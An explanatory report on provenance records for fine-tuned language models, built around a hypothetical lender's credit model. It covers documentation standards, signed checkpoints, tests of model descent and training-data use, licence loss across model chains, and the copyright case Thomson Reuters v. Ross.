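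Someone could of course fill in all these fields falsely, and whether tests on the weights could expose that is a separate problem.

### Existing formats

The lender could base its record on existing documentation formats. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a short document about a model's performance and limitations. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets, which serve the same purpose for datasets. Hugging Face later made the model card its standard documentation page. Its template has sections on bias, risks and limitations, but Chae and colleagues note that these are optional and that developers often write little in them.

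Newer formats cover more of the record, as the table shows.

| Format | What it describes | What the lender would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | A model's performance, limitations and intended use | Dataset versions, training settings, approvals, decision log |
| Datasheet | A dataset's contents, collection, intended uses and licence | Everything about the model |
| AI Act technical documentation (Annex IV) | A high-risk system's versions, its use of other firms' models, the origin, labelling and cleaning of its data, its tests and later changes | File hashes, licences, the base model's test scores, decision log |
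| AI bill of materials (SPDX or CycloneDX) | The models and datasets in a product, with their origins and licences | Approvals, decision log |
| Data and Trust Alliance standards | A dataset's source, history, legal rights, privacy protection, age, type, intended use and restrictions | Everything about the model |

The Annex IV documentation is the only one of these that the lender must produce by law, so it makes sense to build the record around it. The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires providers to explain how they used or modified third-party pre-trained systems, which covers fine-tuning. It also requires test reports dated and signed by the person responsible. But a provider could satisfy the wording without identifying the exact base model file or testing the base model at all. Individual decisions are covered separately by the automatic logging duty in Article 12. *TechOps*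 (2025) offers templates for the Act's documentation.

The bill of materials comes from ordinary software, where it lists every component of a program with its origin and licence. SPDX and CycloneDX are standard formats for such lists, and both now have extensions for AI. Both formats are machine-readable, so a bank with fifty models could search for every model whose list includes a particular dataset. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, point out that these formats specify what to record but assume that somebody has reliable licence information to enter.

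The Data and Trust Alliance, a consortium that works on business standards for data and AI, has a set of data provenance standards. The Open Source Initiative's *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI* lists the eight areas they cover, along with basics such as a unique identifier for each dataset. In March 2025 the standards body OASIS announced a committee to develop the Alliance's standards into formal technical standards, with backers including Cisco, IBM, Intel, Microsoft and Red Hat (OASIS Open, *OASIS to Advance Global Adoption of Data & Trust Alliance's Data Provenance Standards*, 2025). The standards would give the lender a good form for its loan files, particularly the entries on legal rights and restrictions.

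### Logging events as they happen

All of these formats can go out of date as soon as someone changes a prompt. Ojewale and colleagues therefore propose an audit trail, a running log in which small programs attached to the training and deployment tools record whatever happens to the model. The lender's log would start when it registered the loan files. The programs would add entries when training began, when the lender saved and tested each checkpoint, and when CR-1.0 went live. After that, they would record every prompt change and every request to the model.

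People's decisions go into the same log. Ojewale and colleagues distinguish approvals, risk waivers and attestations. A risk waiver allows a limited departure from the usual controls, such as Keller's acceptance of the lower refusal rate until June 2028. An attestation is a formal statement, for instance that a dataset's licence permits its use for training.

Each entry has the same basic fields: a time, the person or program responsible, the type of event, and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. An auditor investigating a complaint about application 88412 could filter the log for everything that happened to CR-1.0 before 2 March 2028. Industries could add their own rules. One suggested rule is that no high-risk model could go live without an earlier approval in the log, which a program could check for.

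To make tampering visible, each entry also contains a hash that depends on the entry before it:

hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Here eᵢ is the content of entry i, hᵢ its hash, and H the hash function. The first entry uses a fixed starting value in place of an earlier hash. If someone backdates an approval in entry 40, its content no longer matches h₄₀. If they recalculate h₄₀, it no longer matches the value that went into entry 41, and so on to the end of the log.

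The chain alone would not reveal tampering by someone who controls the whole log, because that person could recalculate every later hash or delete the last few entries. An outside party needs to hold a recent hash for comparison. Ojewale and colleagues mention external timestamping services, which seem necessary for a lender.

They have written an open-source version in Python. A developer using Hugging Face's software to train models adds a few lines to the training script, and a risk officer records approvals by answering prompts on a command line. This shows that the idea works technically. They have not tested it in a working bank or hospital, and they leave to future research whether auditors would use such logs or whether the logs would change how developers behave.

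Two of the limits they acknowledge would matter to the lender. A log gives the order of events but not their causes. If refusals rise the day after someone changes the prompt, the lender still has to test whether the new prompt caused the rise. A busy system can also produce millions of entries, many of them about identifiable customers. To protect privacy, they suggest logging hashes and redacted summaries, and keeping the full text in a separate store with tighter access.

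### The public summary is a different document

The training summary that developers of general-purpose models must publish differs from a provenance record. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes its template as a "common minimal baseline" for what developers make public.

*Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) explains that regulators and firms that build on a model are entitled to fuller documentation, and that the summary is for everyone else. The summary is meant to help people such as copyright holders enforce their rights, so it names the main data collections and describes the rest in general terms. The template requires more detail about public datasets than about private ones, and it does not require the developer to list individual works or disclose its rules for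 selecting sources.

Margoni and King think this leaves developers too much discretion, and that a summary could satisfy the template even if no one could check it. The more immediate problem for the lender is that a summary of 15 trillion tokens of training text contains no file hash, training settings or test results, so it provides little beyond some background on the base model.

### How complete records are in practice

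The best evidence comes from public models, because anyone can read their documentation. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses data on all 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face and links the modified models to their parent models. One family of linked models, descended from an IBM language model, had 147 members over five generations.

About 67% of the models had a model card, and half of those cards were shorter than about 240 words. Models that belonged to a family almost always had a card, but card quality seems to decline from parent to child. On average, a parent's card was about twice as long as its child's, and about 30% of the modified models had cards containing the phrase "automatically generated" or "generated automatically".

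A short card may be adequate if its writer expects readers to consult the parent model's card as well. But a fine-tune's own card is the only place to explain what changed, and a program that writes cards automatically has no access to the reasons someone chose the training data. Many of these models are also experiments that nobody uses for serious work. A bank's internal records could be much better or much worse than these cards, and we cannot tell which from these figures.

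Popular models are more likely to have a card, and 498 of the 500 that Chae and colleagues examined had one in January 2026. The researchers found safety information for 75.2% of the models, a licence for 85.0% and an acceptable-use policy for only 21.2%. The safety figure is probably too high, because they searched the cards for keywords such as "capabilities", "availability" and "environment", which often appear in text unrelated to safety. Models with more downloads were not better documented, so the lender should not choose a popular model expecting better paperwork.

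Training data is the weakest field. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare their training datasets in machine-readable form.

### Licence terms that disappear

Licences often change as models pass from one developer to the next. Laufer and colleagues compared 320,065 pairs of parent and child models and found different licences in 15%. Most of the changes were to less restrictive licences. Google's Gemma licence, for example, bans certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a modified model to include the licence agreement. When the licence changed, the child most often had an Apache or MIT licence, neither of which bans particular uses.

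*Don't Trust the Label*, a paper from a group at Queen's University in Canada, traces licences from datasets to models to applications on GitHub, a website for sharing software. It covers 232,270 chains, each made up of one dataset, one model trained on it and one application that uses the model. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one of the three had no declared licence. Where all three had one, permissive licences, which allow almost any use, survived from dataset to application 95.1% of the time. No type of licence with stricter conditions survived more than 7% of the time.

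One of their examples is the model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which 1,656 of the applications use. It is labelled Apache 2.0, but nine of its 21 declared datasets have no licence, and three have licences that require derived works to keep the same terms. Lawyers may disagree about whether a dataset's licence binds a model trained on it, and a lender that records only the model's label won't know to ask them.

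These percentages describe chains, so a widely used dataset counts many times. The sample covers only popular models that declare their training data, and Jewitt and colleagues say they do not know whether such models are better or worse than the rest. A tenth of the unlicensed datasets accounted for 89.5% of the cases in which a model with a definite licence had an unlicensed dataset behind it, so a lender could learn a lot by checking for a short list of well-known problem datasets.

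A model can have the correct licence label but lack the licence text. Permissive licences allow reuse on condition that copies include the licence text and copyright notice. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt and colleagues found that 95.8% of 4,077 models labelled with such licences lacked the full text. When a model did have the text and notice, only 5.75% of the applications that used it kept the notice. By contrast, 74.2% of the applications in the study had both items for their own code. Because models so often lack the licence text, the specimen record includes a saved copy.

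In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the licences of 362,424 pairs of models and applications and concluded that 35.5% broke the model's terms. When they applied the compatibility rules from the European Commission's licensing tool, the rate was 3.2%. Most of the gap probably comes from licences written specially for AI models, which older rules do not cover. In 84.9% of the violations, the application's developers had replaced such a licence with a permissive one. The 35.5% figure needs caution because it depends heavily on how one reads these new licences, which courts have rarely tested.

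I would still take the loss of these licences seriously in high-risk work, because they are the ones that restrict use, and some forbid medical decision-making. StarCoder, a model that writes computer code, has a licence of this type, and 314 of the 321 licensed applications built on it had dropped the licence. A hospital that bought a tool with a similar history could break a ban that the tool's documentation doesn't mention.

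### A card for safety

Even with better licences, the lender would not know how a model acquired its behaviour. Many developers now train models on text that other models wrote, or use another model to grade the new model's answers. The new model may pick up the other model's habits, including what it refuses to do, even though the two share no weights. Chae and colleagues propose a "safety card" that would disclose such influences.

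A provenance record should name the base model and exact checkpoint, any other models whose output shaped the new one, and whether people or AI systems supplied the feedback in safety training. It should also describe how the model behaved in specific tests, such as those in which a user disguises a harmful request as fiction or builds up to it over several messages. A general warning that the model "may generate harmful content" is not enough.

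The notice at the end of the card matters most for fine-tuning. It limits the card's safety claims to one release and one checkpoint, and states that anyone who modifies the model should update or replace the card after new tests. The lender could therefore cite the developer's card in its record but not present the results as its own.

Chae and colleagues' template makes numerical benchmark results optional because they consider provenance more important. For a fine-tuned credit model, the benchmark results seem more important, because a model's origin does not show how fine-tuning changed it. The lender needs comparable scores for the base and fine-tuned models, so it should treat the template's boxes for comparing a model with its base as compulsory.

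### Cost and trade secrets

Firms have two main objections to detailed records: they take too much work, and they could give away trade secrets.

Keeping these records takes work, and Ojewale and colleagues don't estimate what their system would cost to run. Training software can supply settings, scores and hashes automatically, so most of the cost is the time people spend describing the data and deciding what to approve. The lender has to do much of that anyway for Annex IV. Good records can also save time. IBM, which helped write the Data and Trust Alliance's standards, tested whether they could speed up its own process for clearing data.

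A more serious version of the objection is that nobody reads long forms. Chae and colleagues acknowledge research showing that compulsory disclosures such as privacy notices often fail to inform consumers, but reply that the readers of model cards are developers, who can use the detail. That is fair, but the automatically generated cards on Hugging Face suggest that the bigger problem may be with the people who are supposed to write them. A short record with a named person responsible for each entry would probably be more useful to an investigator than a long one that software filled in.

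Trade secrets are a poor reason not to keep a provenance record, though they can be a good reason not to make it public. EU law protects information as a trade secret only if it is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its owner takes reasonable steps to protect it. Margoni and King doubt that huge collections of public web pages qualify, but accept that confidential, specialised datasets can. The lender's loan files might well qualify.

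The European Commission's *Article 74* requires providers of high-risk systems to give authorities full access to the documentation and to the training and test data, where the authorities need it for their work. An authority can obtain source code only if it gives reasons, needs the code to assess compliance, and has first found the other evidence insufficient. The authority for a lender is normally its financial supervisor, which is used to handling confidential bank records. *Article 78*, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's online copy of the Act, requires authorities to protect trade secrets in what they receive.

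Companies may still claim secrecy for more than the law protects, which Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes as a challenge for enforcement. Margoni and King propose that an independent authority decide each disputed claim, with the company bearing the burden of proof. They draw on *CK v Dun & Bradstreet*, a data protection case about automated credit assessment, in which the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company can't defeat a request for information just by invoking trade secrecy.

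Confidential inspection does not help a lender that wants to know what went into someone else's base model. Ojewale and colleagues suggest a partial solution for firms that will not share their logs. The developer could publish a signed reference to a log entry that includes the model version and the dataset's hash but not the data. The lender would copy the hash into its own record, and an auditor with access to the developer's files could later confirm that the hash matches.

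## Can a provenance record be checked against the model itself?

A sceptic might want to test three claims in the hypothetical lender's record: that the checkpoint in use is the file the lender tested, that it descends from Example-8B-Instruct, and that the lender trained it only on version 4 of its loan files. Anyone with the file and a trustworthy hash of the tested version can tell almost for certain whether the file has changed. Tests of descent are fairly accurate, especially with access to the weights. The claim about training data is much harder to check. Outsiders can sometimes show that a model learned from particular documents, but nobody can show from the model alone that it learned from no others.

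### Signing a checkpoint

The lender's record contains a hash of CR-1.0. If anyone altered the file, its hash would no longer match the one in the record. But an intruder who can replace the checkpoint may also be able to edit the recorded hash. A digital signature guards against this. The lender signs with a private key that it keeps secret, and the matching public key lets others check a signature but not produce one.

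Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard format for this from the Open Source Security Foundation. It works in four steps:

1. A program calculates a hash for every file that belongs to the model, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens).
2. The program lists these hashes in a manifest.
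3. It signs the manifest with the private key and saves the result as a separate file, so the model itself does not change.
4. Before anyone loads the model, another program recalculates the hashes, compares them with the manifest and checks the signature with the public key.

If an employee swaps a weight file, its hash no longer matches the manifest. If the employee edits the manifest to match, the signature check fails.

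The person checking also needs to know whose key it is. A bank can use its own certificates or Sigstore, a free signing service. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a process in which a developer or an automated training job proves its identity and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate then go into a public log that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. PyPI's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models* advises companies to watch this log for unexpected signatures, because an insider who released a model in the company's name would leave an entry there.

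The lender can check its base model in the same way if the developer signed it. Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue. Without a signature, the lender's hash shows only that the file has not changed since the lender downloaded it.

### A valid signature on a false record

Suppose an engineer at the lender trains CR-1.0 on version 5 of the loan files, which the legal department never approved, and enters "version 4" in the record. The lender then signs the model and the record together. Every later check of the signature will succeed, because neither has changed since. The signature proves that the lender vouched for the record, which will make the error hard to disown, but it doesn't show that the record is true.

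Signed training logs make this kind of error less likely. They are automatic audit trails, like the one that Ojewale and colleagues propose, in which the training software also signs each entry. To falsify the log, the engineer would have to tamper with the software or steal its key.

Hardware attestation guards against tampering with the software. Some processors hold a secret key and can use it to sign a statement of which program they loaded. An auditor who has reviewed that program has to trust the processor's manufacturer, but not the lender's staff. Attestation still would not show where the loan files came from, since a stolen dataset also has a valid hash.

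Little of this is routine yet. Maruseac and colleagues' format can cover a dataset's files, but in 2025 they still listed details of training data sources and hardware as future additions. Cryptographers have also developed zero-knowledge proofs, which could let a company prove that it trained a model on certain data without revealing the data. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints*, consider these proofs impractical because they require too much computation, and a dishonest company would decline to provide one.

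### Testing descent with the weights

Hugging Face does not verify the parent model that a developer names, and *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a finding that more than 60% of models there have no documented parent. The paper also describes a dispute from July 2025, when an anonymous group reported that a statistical pattern in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE had a correlation of 0.927 with the same pattern in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, compared with the usual 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated models. Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's. The analysis then went offline, and no neutral party could rerun it.

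Someone with both sets of weights can now test such a claim rigorously. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, use the fact that every model trained from scratch starts from random numbers. Each layer contains thousands of small processing units in an arbitrary order, so unit 17 in one model has no special relation to unit 17 in a separately trained model. Fine-tuning adjusts the units but keeps their order.

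The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, then checks whether the pairs fall in the same order. It then calculates a p-value, the probability of a match at least this close if the two models had started independently. Zhu and colleagues tried the test on all 210 pairs among 21 models with the same architecture, and it identified all 69 related pairs. The developers of one of those models had trained the base model on another 750 billion tokens. The lender's fine-tuning used 600 million tokens, so the test should easily link its model to the base model.

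A dishonest developer could defeat this test by shuffling the units, which does not change the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test that realigns the units first. It gives no exact p-value, but it separated related from unrelated models even after the researchers had retrained whole layers from scratch. Other weight-based methods are less robust, and *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) warns that long further training or structured pruning (removing whole parts of a model) can substantially change the features these methods rely on.

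These tests are better at identifying a model's family than its exact release. In a small trial, Bin Adil and Aamir's tool found the right parent for all 13 models whose parent was in its database, and it attributed no model to the wrong parent. But it reports a tie when a model matches two closely related bases, such as versions 0.1 and 0.3 of Mistral-7B. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) reports that existing methods often fail to tell related models apart. The lender would still need the hash in its record to show that it used release 2.1 and not 2.0.

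Perfect scores also need scrutiny. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) compares the internal patterns behind models' refusals, and its method identified the right base family for all 76 modified models. However, the method chose from six families that always included the correct one, which may not be the case in a real dispute.

### Testing descent by asking questions

A competitor or customer usually cannot get the weights and can only send prompts. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, developed a test for this situation. They send the same random prompts to the suspect model g and the possible parent f, and calculate how often the two give the same next token:

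μ = (number of prompts on which f and g agree) / (total number of prompts)

No fixed value of μ proves descent, because unrelated models also agree some of the time. The test therefore also measures the suspect's agreement with control models that are not its ancestors. It reports descent only if the suspect agrees with f significantly more than with every control, after correcting for multiple comparisons.

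On more than 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters, using 3,000 prompts each, the test found 80–90% of the true parent relationships, and 90–95% of the parents it named were correct. When the testers named a suspected parent in advance, almost every positive result was correct. This is encouraging for checking provenance records, because they always name a parent.

The test's accuracy depends heavily on the choice of controls. With only four randomly chosen controls, fewer than 10% of the positive results were correct on the more varied of the two benchmarks. Two medical models may agree often because both learned medical language, so using general models as controls would make them look related. An investigator testing the lender's model would therefore want other credit models among the controls.

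*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) later found a more serious weakness when it retested the method on 770 pairs of models. The method's AUC, a score on which 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.988 when every model received plain prompts. It fell to 0.556 when each model received prompts in its recommended format, as it would in normal use. With these formatted prompts and a threshold set to allow 1% false positives, the method found only 19.4% of related pairs.

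Their own method tests for inherited mistakes. It selects 40 multiple-choice questions on which the parent confidently gives the same wrong answer even when the options are reordered. It favours questions on which an unrelated model does not make the same mistake. A suspect model that gives the same wrong answers as the parent probably inherited them. The method found 87.8% of related pairs at the same 1% false-positive rate.

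Neither study tested its method against a developer trying to evade detection. Both methods also require the tester to send their own prompts to the model. An applicant whom CR-1.0 has refused cannot do that, so testing the lender's model would require the lender's cooperation or an order from an authority.

### Marked documents

Membership inference tests whether a model trained on a document by checking whether the model predicts the text unusually well. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that such tests often flag examples that merely resemble the training data. In their hypothetical court case, an auditor presents a positive result and the accused company discredits it by showing how often the test makes this mistake.

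*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) argues that convincing proof that a model was trained on particular data requires a low false-positive rate. To measure that rate, a tester has to know how the model would have scored if it had been trained without the disputed data, and outside a laboratory nobody has that version of the model.

Data owners can avoid the problem by marking their documents before releasing them. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (Li, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) does this with invisible characters. Suppose a trusted organisation gives a publisher 100 possible marks. The publisher picks one at random, registers the choice so that it cannot switch later, and inserts the mark throughout its documents.

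Each mark consists of a cue, placed mostly in one passage, and a reply, placed in the next. A model that trains on enough of these documents learns to produce the reply after the cue. To test a model, the publisher sends it passages that contain the cue and counts how often it produces the reply. The publisher then does the same with the 99 marks it never used. If the model did not train on the documents, the real mark has no advantage over the others, so the chance that its reply appears most often is at most 1 in 100.

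Li and colleagues tested Mistral-7B and LLaMA-2-7B on blogs, poems and news articles, usually with 40 marked documents among 1,000. They detected 96.7% of the marks, which corresponds to 29 of 30. The unused marks produced no replies in more than 100,000 attempts.

The marks survived typing errors, substituted synonyms and most of the standard programs for cleaning training data, but none survived paraphrasing by another model or translation into another language and back. A developer who knows about the marks can also remove the invisible characters with a simple filter. Removing them would hide the use of the data but would not cause false accusations.

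The lender used full fine-tuning, but the experiments covered only adapters, and Li and colleagues do not claim the method works for every kind of full fine-tuning. The method also needs dozens of marked documents, so it would not help a borrower who wants to know whether the lender trained on a single loan file. It would better suit a company that sells written credit reports and wants to catch customers who train models on those reports without permission.

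### Distributional fingerprints

Marking doesn't help with data that has already leaked. For that, Huang and colleagues compare the general character of a model's output with the owner's data. They start with prompts that suggest no topic, such as a blank question or the word "however", so that the model draws on what it learned in fine-tuning. They then vary the answers to create new prompts, and repeat this until they have about 2,000 samples of the model's output.

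The next step is to compare these samples with 2,000 of the owner's documents in both meaning and vocabulary. The vocabulary comparison gives most weight to words that are much more common in the documents than in ordinary language. The final score is:

similarity = m / exp(k × γ)

Here m measures how closely the meanings match, γ measures the difference in vocabulary, and k sets how heavily that difference counts. A model therefore needs to match in both meaning and vocabulary to score well. Huang and colleagues repeat the calculation on random resamples of the texts and report use of the data only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is above 0.5.

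The tests used Pythia-2.8B, Qwen3-4B and Llama3-8B with two medical collections and one of American court decisions. In one experiment, the Qwen model was fine-tuned on paraphrased doctor-patient conversations from a medical website. Its output scored 0.667 against the original conversations and 0.447 against similar ones written by ChatGPT. The method also worked on models that had learned from the data only indirectly, through distillation.

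Overall, it detected 95.62% of the models that had used the data and wrongly flagged 4.38% of those that had not. These are averages over the range of thresholds that worked well in the same experiments, so the error rates on new data could be higher.

The fingerprint identifies a source of data, not an exact file. It gave positive results even when the owner's sample contained none of the records used in training. That helps an owner who does not know which records someone took, but the test cannot show that any particular record was used in training. If two banks write their loan files similarly, the test may not show which bank's files a model was trained on. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence weakens when the disputed data make up a small part of a large mixture. A credit model that answers only "approve" or "refuse" would produce too little text to compare.

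### How often a positive result is right

Even a fairly accurate test can produce mostly false accusations if few of the tested models used the data. Suppose an owner tests 1,000 models, 20 of which trained on its data. If the test detects 80% of those 20 and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it flags 16 models that used the data and 49 that did not.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
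| Used the data | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Did not use the data | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 65 flagged models, about 25%, used the data. This share is small because the false-positive rate, though low, applies to the 980 models that did not use the data, while the detection rate applies to the 20 that did. Even with Huang and colleagues' better error rates, only about 31% of the flags would be correct.

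Other evidence changes the result much more. Suppose the owner tests only the 40 companies that once had access to its data, and half of them trained on it. The same test would then flag 16 companies correctly and one wrongly, so 94% of the flags would be right.

In a dispute, a positive result from a broad search therefore justifies asking a company for its training logs and data contracts, but not accusing it. Zhang and colleagues say that their descent scores should not be the only basis for attribution or enforcement. A registered mark is stronger evidence, because the owner fixed the false-positive rate before the test and could lower it by registering more marks. Li and colleagues suggest that such results might encourage judges to presume that the company used the documents, leaving the company to rebut the presumption. They also note that the weight of this evidence will depend on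 how legal standards develop.

### Why no test can show that data were not used

A negative result does not clear the lender. Every test of data use starts by assuming that the model did not use the data, then looks for evidence that it did. Finding none does not prove the assumption, so Huang and colleagues label a negative result "insufficient evidence". The model may have been trained on too few of the documents to leave a detectable trace, or the developer may have paraphrased them or removed the marks. In the example above, the test missed four of the 20 models that had used the data.

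The lender's record makes the problem harder because the lender states that it used only its own loan files. To confirm that from the model, an investigator would have to rule out every other dataset. The weights contain no list of sources, and a few hundred extra files among 400,000 might change the weights no more than a different random seed would.

The better evidence comes from the training process. An attested log could show that the training program read only the files with the recorded hash. An investigator could also repeat the run with the same data, code and seed. If the result had the same hash as CR-1.0, the recorded data would be enough to explain the whole model. An exact match is hard to get because parallel processors may add numbers in a different order each time, and the small rounding differences change the hash. Both methods cover only the lender's own training. If the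 base model's developer had trained on another bank's leaked loan files, neither method would reveal it.

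## What must a legal review settle before data are used for fine-tuning?

According to the hypothetical lender's provenance record, its legal department approved the loan files for training on 19 April 2027. The entry is worth only as much as the review behind it, and it is far easier to leave a record out of a dataset than to get it out of a trained model. Before fine-tuning, the lawyers need to answer six questions:

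1. Who holds rights in the data?
2. Which contracts or licences govern their use?
3. Do they contain personal or confidential information?
4. Does the purpose for which someone collected them cover training?
5. Do they represent the people whom the model will judge?
6. Did another model write any of them, and do its terms allow this use?

Taking the questions in this order saves money, because a lawyer can often answer the first two from the contracts and a sample of the data, and a "no" may end the project before anyone has paid for bias tests. Each source in the dataset needs its own answers, since a single loan file can hold a customer's statements, a credit bureau's report and a surveyor's valuation.

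### Why a web-scale corpus gets a different review

The developer of a base model cannot trace the owner of every page in 15 trillion tokens of text, so its lawyers write general rules, such as skipping websites that refuse automated copying. The AI Act allows this approach, since it requires the developer to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

The lender has 400,000 files from its own system, and a person can read only some of them. Suppose a reviewer reads 1,000 randomly chosen files and finds no medical letters. She can then be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of all the files contain one (the usual rule of thumb is three divided by the sample size). Up to about 1,200 files could still contain medical letters, so she would also search the full set for words such as "diagnosis".

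Some risks are greater with a small fine-tuning dataset than with text collected from the web. The dataset may include details that customers, patients or clients gave in confidence, whereas most web pages are public. Firms also tend to fine-tune on the best material in their field, which may belong to a company that already sells a product in that field. The leading American case is about a start-up that used such a company's material.

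### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a database of court decisions. The decisions are free for anyone to use, but Westlaw's editors add headnotes, short statements of the points of law in a decision, each linked to the relevant passage. Ross Intelligence wanted to build a search engine that answered plain-language legal questions with passages from decisions. Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025) reports that Ross asked to license Westlaw's content for training and Thomson Reuters refused. Ross then bought training material from a contractor, LegalEase Solutions.

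According to Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, the contractor LegalEase supplied about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages from decisions, labelled "great", "good", "topical" or "irrelevant". The drafters based many of the questions on headnotes, and the "great" passage was usually the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote. Ross's program therefore learned from Westlaw's editors both how to frame a legal question and which passage answers it. The program never showed users a headnote, and it wasn't a generative model. It could only return passages from a bank of about ten million public decisions. But a fine-tuning dataset has much the same form as the memos, with questions paired with good answers.

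In 2023 the trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, left most of the issues in the case to a jury. He changed his mind in February 2025 and decided most of the copyright claim himself, in favor of Thomson Reuters (Bibas, 2025, *Memorandum Opinion*). He had compared 2,830 headnotes with the memo questions and the court decisions. For 2,243 of them, the question was so close to the headnote, and so unlike the decision, that he thought no reasonable juror could doubt the copying.

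Ross's main defence was fair use, an American doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original. According to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use*, Bibas found that purpose and market effect favoured Thomson Reuters, and the other two favoured Ross.

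On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld his decision, in the first ruling by a federal appeals court on whether AI training can be fair use. The court first held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright. The law requires only a minimal "creative spark", and an editor has to choose which legal issue a headnote will cover, which facts to include and how to word the point.

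The court then rejected fair use. On the purpose of the use, it said that training a program on headnotes was "arguably" slightly different from showing them to readers, but was an intermediate step towards a legal research service like Westlaw. It called the use "minimally transformative at best" (quoted in TechSpot, *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial*, 2026). On market effect, it found that the market for licensing headnotes as training text is "rapidly developing" (quoted in Mills, *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, 2026). Thomson Reuters had not licensed the headnotes to others for this purpose, but had trained its own AI search tool on them.

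Ross's competition with Westlaw carried great weight. Montgomery-Reeves notes that Ross ran advertisements comparing itself with Westlaw, charged similar prices and won over some of Westlaw's law firms, and that its executives hoped it would replace Westlaw. Her summary of the holding relies on Ross having "aspired to be a direct competitor" and having used the headnotes for a very similar purpose.

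Mills overstates the ruling in taking it to mean that training is never fair use where a licensing market exists or is emerging. A hospital that trained a program on headnotes to sort its own legal mail would have a much better argument for fair use than Ross, because it would take no customers from Westlaw. The decision also binds only the federal courts of Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands.

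How the Third Circuit's ruling applies to generative models is uncertain. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court emphasized that this was not a generative AI case, but that copyright lawyers expect others to test its reasoning almost immediately. Madigan (2026), writing for a group that represents copyright owners, argues in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that the ruling should concern those defendants. A generative model writes new text, which makes its use of the originals look more transformative than Ross's, but it can also replace many more kinds of work.

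### The merger objection

Authors Alliance, a non-profit that filed a brief supporting Ross, argues in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the appeal court was wrong on both points. It says the judges misapplied the merger doctrine and did "a disservice to fair use".

The merger doctrine follows from the rule that copyright protects the expression of an idea but not the idea itself. If there are only a few ways to state an idea, owning the wording would amount to owning the idea, so copyright doesn't protect the wording. Headnotes seem like good candidates for merger because no one can own a point of law, and there may not be many good ways to state one in two sentences. Their editors must state the point accurately, normally in no more than 800 characters, and generally follow the court's own language.

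The selection of the 2,243 headnotes partly answers this objection. Bibas kept only those where the copied wording differed markedly from the judge's, so there was at least one other way to state each point. But the merger doctrine can apply when there are only a few possible wordings, and two is still only a few. The objection seems strongest for plain statements of settled law and weakest for headnotes whose editor had to choose which facts mattered.

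The dispute matters most to a legal review when the training data consist of someone's notes on public material, such as summaries of medical guidelines or commentary on tax rules. At least in the Third Circuit, it is now risky to approve such notes as mere restatements of public facts, as a lawyer might have done before the appeal.

### Where the copies came from

Ross did not copy the headnotes itself, but by the time of the appeal it no longer disputed that LegalEase had copied them or that Ross was responsible for what LegalEase did. A company that buys training data therefore needs to know how the seller made the data. A dataset deserves particular suspicion if a third party derived it from material whose owner has already refused a licence.

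How a company obtained its copies can also matter, separately from how it used them. Mills reports that in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a district court ruled in 2025 that training a model on books was fair use but storing pirated copies of them was not. The case settled for $1.5 billion.

European law has specific copyright exceptions rather than a general fair use defence. The most relevant one, in the 2019 copyright directive, allows copying for text and data mining if the firm has lawful access and the owner hasn't reserved the right. A separate database right can protect a collection of plain facts if someone invested substantially in gathering them. A European firm that trained on a rival's database might therefore need permission even if nothing in the database was original.

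### What the contract allows

Permission to read data often does not include permission to train on them. A contract with a credit bureau may let a bank use reports "to assess applications" but forbid it to develop products with them. Contracts can also override the European text and data mining exception, so a firm with a subscription should read its terms before relying on the exception.

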